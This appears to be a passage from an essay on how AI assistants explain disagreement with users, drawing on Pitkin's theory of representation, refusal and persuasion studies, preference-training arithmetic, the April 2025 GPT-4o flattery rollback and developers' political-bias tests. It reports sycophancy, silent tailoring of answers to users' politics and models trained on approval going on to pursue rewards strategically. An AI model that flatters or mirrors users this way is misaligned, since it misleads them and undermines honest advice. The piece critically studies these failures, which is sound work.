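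Users don't always reward agreement, though. In the study of self-driving cars described by the University of Florida, people became more sceptical when a chatbot moved toward their opinion and complimented them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), where chatbots had a party identity, people trusted AI less after a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them than after it agreed. Trust was also lower when a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, so some of the loss may come from surprise rather than disagreement. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, it is another reason not to treat trust as a measure of quality, because the conversations that lowered trust also reduced polarization.

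People may trust an answer because of how they asked the question. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers to political questions more than its other answers. After reading the conversations, the researchers suggested that people often phrase political questions to match what they already believe, and so get answers they like.

### Refusals with and without explanations

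Research on refusals comes closest to comparing explained and unexplained unwelcome answers from an AI. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each read 18 exchanges with an AI system. Some of its answers were correct and some were invented. Depending on the group, the system refused to answer never, occasionally or often. Some groups saw only a statement that it was unable to answer, while others also saw a reason, such as a lack of relevant information or conflicting information.

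Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. This fits Pitkin's concern with persistence, since an explanation that people accept for one refusal may sound habitual by the sixth. The finding suggests that an assistant that disagrees with the café owner on nine subjects out of ten can't rely on explaining each disagreement to keep her goodwill.

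People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred invented answers to refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. They didn't think a system's answers were more accurate if it sometimes refused to answer. People who especially dislike uncertainty rated the refusing systems worst, and they might also rate poorly an assistant that tells them how unsure it is about job losses.

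Earlier studies reviewed by Nahar and colleagues had similar results. Wester and others found that short refusals without justification frustrated people more than informative ones. Zheng and others found that people liked explained refusals more than direct ones, but liked getting what they had asked for even more.

Refusing is still different from disagreeing, because a refusal leaves the question unanswered and its explanation is about the system's limits. When the assistant tells the café owner that she is probably wrong about her two employees, it answers her question and explains its answer in terms of her café. She might find that more useful than a refusal, or more insulting. Nahar and colleagues also left out polarizing topics such as politics and religion, so their results can't show how people react to explanations on contested questions.

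### Winning the argument

AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win a £1,000 bonus. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

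AI's advantage seems to come mostly from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, expert humans could tie with it after coaching.

Differences in format and purpose may explain why this result differs from that of the Midwestern letters, in which longer arguments persuaded no better than short ones. Someone in a conversation has to read what the other side writes to reply, and the persuader can respond to each objection. The AI systems' messages were also meant to persuade, whereas the letters mostly informed people of a position.

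Information can be a good reason to change one's mind, so these results don't show that the AI systems tricked anyone. But a lot of information is hard to check. Suppose the assistant answers the café owner's one sentence about her employees with twelve facts about wages, prices and staff turnover. She might give in because she can't answer all twelve, even if three are wrong and five have nothing to do with cafés like hers. If she did, that would show that the assistant is persuasive, which we already know. A single figure that she can compare with her payroll gives her a better chance of catching a mistake.

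A persuasive assistant could also score well on a test that counted how often users came to agree with it. If a developer trained it on that measure, it would learn to win arguments whichever side it took.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares explained and unexplained disagreement by an AI assistant on contested questions. No such experiment has turned up elsewhere, though one may exist. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

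Participants would first give their opinion on an issue such as the minimum wage, their main reason for it and a few facts about their situation. An assistant would then disagree with them, whichever side they were on, so that the results wouldn't depend on the political direction of the disagreement. Each participant would get one of four kinds of reply. The table shows what the café owner might read if the increase were a dollar an hour.

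| Kind of reply | What the assistant adds to "I disagree. I think the minimum wage should go up." |
|---|---|
| No reason | Nothing |
| Empty reason | "An increase would have a positive effect on many workers and their families, and on the communities they live in." |
| Sound reason | "Your two youngest work 40 hours a week between them, so it would cost you about 40 dollars a week, or 4 cents a sale." |
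| Flawed reason | "Your two youngest work 40 hours a week between them, so it would cost you about 4 dollars a week, or less than half a cent a sale." |

The last three replies should be about the same length, because otherwise people might be responding to the amount of text. The flawed reply matters most, because if participants accepted it as readily as the sound one, a developer could learn almost nothing about quality from acceptance. The researchers would have to correct the mistake in the flawed reply afterwards.

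Arithmetic can't settle the part of the question about values, so some participants should get a reason based on values. The sound version could appeal to something they had said they cared about, and the poor version to something they had never mentioned. People from both sides of the question could rate these reasons in advance.

The experiment would need two more groups, one in which the assistant agrees with the participant and another in which it presents several views without taking a side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a neutral AI as a baseline because affirming someone's views and challenging them may each have separate effects. A study that compares only agreement with disagreement can't show whether people liked the agreement or disliked the disagreement.

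The experiment should measure satisfaction and trust, since developers care about them, but also whether participants understood the reply. Researchers could ask participants to explain what the assistant thought and why, and to give the best argument on the other side. They could also check whether anyone spotted the mistake about the 4 dollars. The senators' tailored letters would have scored well on satisfaction but badly on whether readers could explain what the senator thought and why. Letting participants choose which assistant to use for another conversation a week later would give better evidence of what they want than asking them.

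An experiment could test persistence by having each participant discuss five subjects with an assistant that disagrees on either one or four. If explanations of disagreement work like explanations of refusals, sound reasons would help when the assistant disagrees on one subject but might not when it disagrees on four. Half of the participants could also read a critic's claim that the developer has a political motive, as in Robison's experiments. This could show whether the claim weakens a reason people can check for themselves less than one they have to take on trust.

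The experiment would need to be much larger than Naveed and Fain's. A common rule of thumb is that comparing the averages of two groups takes about 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. For a small difference of 0.2, that is

16 / 0.2² = 400

people in each of the six groups, or 2,400 in all, before adding the tests of persistence and motive. That is well below the number of people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

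Users might be just as satisfied with "I disagree" as with a sound reason, and a developer could then shorten its assistant's answers without lowering its ratings. The assistant would still have to give the café owner its reason by Pitkin's standard. If it left out the figure of 4 cents a sale, she couldn't respond that her other staff would want raises too.

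## Developers' written rules, training and tests compared with the standard

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic does the same in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. Both companies ask their models for much of what Pitkin asks of representatives. But models also learn from training, and the users whose ratings feed into that training judge answers very differently from how voters judge representatives.

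### What the documents ask for

OpenAI organized the new Spec around five values. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, cause as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and work with care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions can't address every situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi still sees the Spec as a set of rules, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

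Users can switch some of these rules off. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separated root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules about being objective and not being sycophantic were defaults in the February 2025 version. This fits Pitkin's standard well enough, because if the café owner asks for a fiery speech against a higher minimum wage, she knows she is getting a speech and won't mistake it for the assistant's assessment.

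Suppose a user who believes governments shouldn't set wages asks why the minimum wage hasn't gone up in twenty years, when it has gone up three times. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises like this one, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to state facts plainly where the evidence is clear, even if they are unwelcome, and to be reticent mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should therefore correct the user about the three increases, but has no such duty to correct the user's belief about whether governments should set wages.

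OpenAI's position on users' interests comes close to the repair suggested earlier for Pitkin's standard, in which people decide for themselves after hearing a fair case. In a passage quoted by Zvi, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to information or consequences she has overlooked, and it can bring these up, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

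Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he says yes. It would briefly resist his wish, for a reason he gave it, and then leave the choice to him. Zvi thinks users should be able to set firmer limits on themselves, which would give more weight to their earlier judgment. Pitkin's standard doesn't settle which of a person's conflicting wishes should take priority.

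Both companies also reject mirroring. In one of OpenAI's new examples, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits the power of government agencies. The good answer reports what supporters and critics think, and the bad one gives only the critics' side. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that request from what it thinks he wants to hear. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides of a political divide.

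Zvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The Supreme Court example has this weakness, because the user asked for news and there was nothing to disagree about. It would have been harder if the user had given a poor argument against the decision and asked whether the model agreed.

The documents differ most from Pitkin's standard on the reasons a model owes its user. OpenAI wants models to be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In an example reported by Infobae, a model comparing job offers can use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states this assumption and lets her correct it. The same rule would improve a model's explanations of why it disagrees. But a model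 could be truthful and open about its assumptions and still give the café owner a reason that has nothing to do with her café.

Anthropic goes further in one respect, because it wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognize. A model that did this well could tell the café owner how a well-informed person might disagree with its view, which a good explanation should include.

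Rules about single answers also can't prevent persistent conflict with one group of users. OpenAI did address repetition in the February 2025 Spec, warning that avoiding subjects on a large scale "may shut out some viewpoints from public life", as quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*. Because that warning is about avoidance, it wouldn't cover a model that discusses every subject and nearly always sides with the same people.

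### Does reticence satisfy the standard?

Anthropic asks Claude, by default, not to volunteer its opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may politely decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. This is reticence, meaning the assistant withholds its opinion on a contested question but still sets out facts and arguments.

A reticent assistant might tell the café owner, "I'd rather not take a side on whether the minimum wage should go up. But your two youngest work 40 hours a week between them, so a raise of a dollar an hour would cost you about 4 cents a sale, or several times that if your other staff want raises too. The best argument for the increase is that low-paid workers can't hold out for better wages, and the best argument against it is that some people will lose a first job they badly need."

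There is a good case that this reply meets Pitkin's standard. The assistant used its own judgment about the cost and responded to the reason the café owner gave. It didn't contradict her view of the minimum wage, so it had no disagreement on that point to explain. A member of Parliament eventually has to vote, but nothing forces an assistant to announce a position, and it has no special authority on how to weigh jobs against pay. Small nudges to millions of users would also give it a great deal of political influence, which nobody chose it to have.

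The first objection is that a member of Parliament who abstains on every controversial vote is never at odds with her town but isn't doing her job, because Pitkin also requires representatives to act independently. The café owner also asked for the assistant's opinion. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes telling AI advisers that they aren't decision-makers but should give a recommendation if the user wants one and they know enough about the situation. The proposal is about users' decisions, and it is less clear that it should extend to their political opinions.

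A more serious problem is that an assistant can withhold its opinion and still slant what it presents. Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races ask it the same election questions from their own accounts, with its memory of them on and off. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). But with memory on, its answers leaned slightly more toward the user's party, apparently because of what they emphasized.

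The shift was 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a scale from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans). No user would notice that in a single answer, but it is still the silent tailoring that OpenAI's Supreme Court example forbids, and a user who sees ChatGPT decline to pick a candidate has little reason to look for it. The audit isn't a fair test of the new Spec, because OpenAI had published it only two days earlier and, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, said its current models didn't yet fully reflect it.

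The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election with 167 users, who asked whom they should have voted for given a priority such as the cost of childcare. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that this time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. The lean toward the user's own party was slightly smaller, at 0.08 standard deviations, and no longer statistically significant. Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice had cited an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. Some of ChatGPT's reticence may therefore have come from special arrangements for the election.

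An AI that names a candidate isn't necessarily doing worse than one that stays silent. If a user says she cares most about childcare, the AI can compare the candidates' plans on childcare and give her a reason based on her own priority. She can also argue with a recommendation, whereas she probably won't notice if the AI changes what it emphasizes.

The study in which models had to name one candidate in each midterm race supports the same conclusion. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). These models weren't copying local voters. The consumer versions of both declined to choose, but this doesn't show that they are neutral, because a model can reveal a strong leaning in one setting and not in another. The test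 may also have created part of the leaning, since a model ordered to pick someone may not have had a preference beforehand.

Reticence therefore satisfies the standard only on the question of values, and only if the assistant presents the facts and arguments fairly. The café owner loses little if the assistant won't say how many lost jobs are too many, but she loses a lot if it also won't say that her estimate of the cost looks too high, because her interests justify that disagreement. When she asks for its opinion directly, the assistant should say why it is declining, just as a member who abstains should tell her town why she didn't vote.

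### How ratings can train a model to agree

Voters usually judge a representative after several years, when they have felt some effects of her decisions and heard her opponents' criticism. But a user can rate an answer seconds after reading it, having heard only from the assistant.

Developers use ratings like these in training. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

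The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Suppose answer A agrees with the café owner, answer B disagrees with her, and the two are equally good in every other way. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the odds in its favour are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of those odds:

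r_A − r_B = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Developers don't let the assistant chase this score without limit, because it might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The assistant that does best under this rule has

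new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

With β = 0.1, a fairly weak preference among raters multiplies the old odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. An assistant that used to agree half the time would now agree 98% of the time.

The table shows how often the assistant would end up agreeing if it started at 50%.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
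|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

This training produces mirroring rather than a fixed political leaning because the reward model scores each answer together with the message it replies to. The café owner and the warehouse worker both include their opinions in their messages. If raters tend to reward agreement with the user's stated opinion, the assistant learns to oppose a higher minimum wage when talking to the café owner and support it when talking to the warehouse worker.

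The calculation assumes that training reaches the best possible result under this rule, which real training may not do. Developers also reward other things, including accuracy. The 60% figure is also an assumption, although there is evidence that raters' preferences lean this way. *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I'm Wrong* (Willems, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers studied five AI assistants and found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching a user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Willems adds that training on preferences is only one cause of sycophancy.

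Good explanations could offset the effect if raters valued them enough. If the agreeing answer gave no reason, a disagreeing answer with a good reason would match it only if raters preferred that answer to the same disagreement without a reason in 60% of comparisons. Training would favour the explained disagreement only if that share were above 60%. Nobody seems to have measured how often raters prefer explained to unexplained disagreement, which is another reason to run the experiment comparing them.

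The harm might also extend beyond agreement with users. Ye and colleagues describe research by Denison and others in which models trained to seek users' approval in simple conversations went on to pursue rewards more strategically. Standard harmlessness training didn't reliably prevent this.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The company said the update had made the model's default personality "overly flattering or agreeable", as Peters reported in *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be 'uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress'*.

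OpenAI explained that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. webAI's *Sycophant LLMs and the case for specialized intelligence* describes the mistake as relying too much on short-term approval.

An invented example shows how adding one reward can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the older reward gives a frank answer a lead of 0.2 over a flattering one, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer a lead of 0.4. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by

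(0.8 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.08

If ratings make up half of the combined reward, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher. With the same β of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of flattery by about 2.7, even though neither reward changed and nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that a few expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before it released the update. It went ahead because the model had done well in standard evaluations and in small trials with users. None of the checks OpenAI used to approve a release tested specifically for sycophancy.

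This already went against OpenAI's written rules. Two months earlier, OpenAI had written in the Spec that its models should act like a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas, as The Decoder reported at the time. But the new reward was based on what users clicked on, and training followed that reward instead of the Spec.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes meant to reduce sycophancy, although Ye and colleagues note that the model remained substantially sycophantic on a benchmark of open-ended personal advice. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also updated GPT-6 to use less flattery with people on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Less flattery is welcome, but a model can still select one-sided facts without it.

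### Who should judge the explanations

If ratings reward agreement, developers need another way to hold an assistant to its explanations. In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2014) distinguishes two kinds of accountability, a distinction that helps compare the alternatives.

Agent-accountability is what an estate agent owes the client who hired him. The client can demand an account of his work, judge it by any criteria she likes, and dismiss him, even just because she finds his style irritating. Forensic accountability is what someone owes a court or other tribunal, which can judge his actions only by a standard laid down in advance.

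Waldron argues that the account matters even when nobody is about to be punished. The estate agent has to tell his client what he has done, rather than leave her to find out, and make sure as far as possible that she understands. If a lease is complicated, he has the first responsibility for making it clear.

The café owner can give the assistant a thumbs-down for disagreeing without asking why it disagreed, and training will still respond to the penalty. She has a client's power to punish, but she skips the explanation she would need to use that power well.

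Waldron also warns against confusing accountability with instructions. Burke refused to let the voters of Bristol instruct him, but in 1777 he sent them a long account of his votes and speeches on the American crisis. An assistant can likewise refuse to let users dictate its assessment and still answer to them for it. Training on user ratings blurs this difference, because users who reward agreement are in effect instructing the assistant to agree.

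Alternatively, a developer could delay the ratings, asking the café owner about the conversation a month later or after she has read the best reply to the assistant's argument. She would still judge by her own criteria, but she would know more. If better-informed raters chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time instead of 60%, the assistant in the table would agree in 12% of cases instead of 98%. That would be too low if the user was right in more than 12% of cases, so even delayed ratings shouldn't be the only reward. Delay also helps with some questions more than others. After a month she may know whether she had to let anyone go, but she won't have learned how many lost jobs would be too many. And if the assistant has changed her mind in the meantime, she may rate it highly for that reason alone.

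Another option is to have graders check the explanations themselves against the earlier list of what an explanation should contain. This is closer to a tribunal, because the standard is set in advance. Agreeing with the user would not raise the grade by itself, so the model would have less incentive to mirror her. But the user would lose her say over what counts as a good explanation, and graders who share the model's leaning may rate its reasons too highly. Graders and users could also divide the judging. Graders can check whether the figure of 4 cents a sale is correct, and the café owner can say whether cost was what worried her.

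Outside audits are also like tribunals, and they can find patterns that no single user could see, as the Princeton audit did. Its two judges were AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which could share blind spots. Auditors also can't vote an assistant out, but Waldron points out that accountability often runs through intermediaries, as when ministers answer to Parliament and Parliament answers to voters. An audit can work similarly if it gives users the account they need to decide whether to keep using a product. In ancient Athens, officials faced a comparable audit at the end of their term, at which citizens could bring complaints.

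A tribunal also needs a standard, and developers write their own. Waldron contrasts agency with a legal trust, in which the person who creates the trust sets its terms and the beneficiary can usually complain only that the trustee has broken them. A user who thinks ChatGPT should be more willing to give opinions is in the beneficiary's position, because she objects to the Spec itself and can't show that ChatGPT broke it.

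OpenAI has given the public some influence over those terms. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says a main reason for having the Spec is that more people should be able to understand and help shape AI. A survey is a better source of rules than thumbs-up ratings, because respondents are thinking about how a model should treat everyone rather than whether it has just pleased them. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to adopt, so the respondents were advising it, much as the voters of Bristol advised Burke.

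### What the developers' political tests leave out

OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI never defined "bias" but scored several behaviours, including expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side of a contested topic. The test also penalized dismissing the user's viewpoint and declining to engage without a good reason.

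Several of these measures fit Pitkin's standard. An assistant that becomes angrier because the user is angry is mirroring her, and one that gives only one side makes it harder for her to judge for herself. But a test that treats expressing a political opinion as a fault rewards reticence. The good reply to the café owner described earlier would lose points for leaning to one side, while a vague summary of both sides could get a perfect score even if it never mentioned her employees.

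Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It gives a model pairs of requests that take opposing political sides, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative. Another model then judges whether both requests got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the first model refused either request.

This is better at detecting a double standard, because a long, careful essay for one side and three grudging paragraphs for the other would stand out. It also catches a model that avoids trouble by refusing. But most people who ask for an essay aren't asking whether the model agrees with them. A model could write excellent essays for both sides and still abandon its position as soon as the café owner says she is disappointed in it.

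*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader OpenAI evaluation suite that measures how well models follow the Spec. Such tests can show whether training has brought a model closer to its written rules, which the GPT-4o update showed is worth checking. But they don't test whether the rules are right, so if the Spec doesn't require a reason that bears on the user's own interests, a model can pass without giving one.

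That requirement is the part of Pitkin's standard that the two political tests don't measure. They measure slant, unequal help and unwanted opinions, but not whether an assistant that disagreed with someone gave her a good reason. They also give little evidence of whether it would change its answer if she replied with a better argument.

A developer could start to fill this gap with a small change to its existing tests. It could ask a model the café owner's question twice, once with her payroll figures and once with those of a café where fifteen people earn the minimum wage, and compare the explanations. If the model disagreed with both owners in the same words, it would have been even-handed but would not have given either owner a reason that related to her own café.
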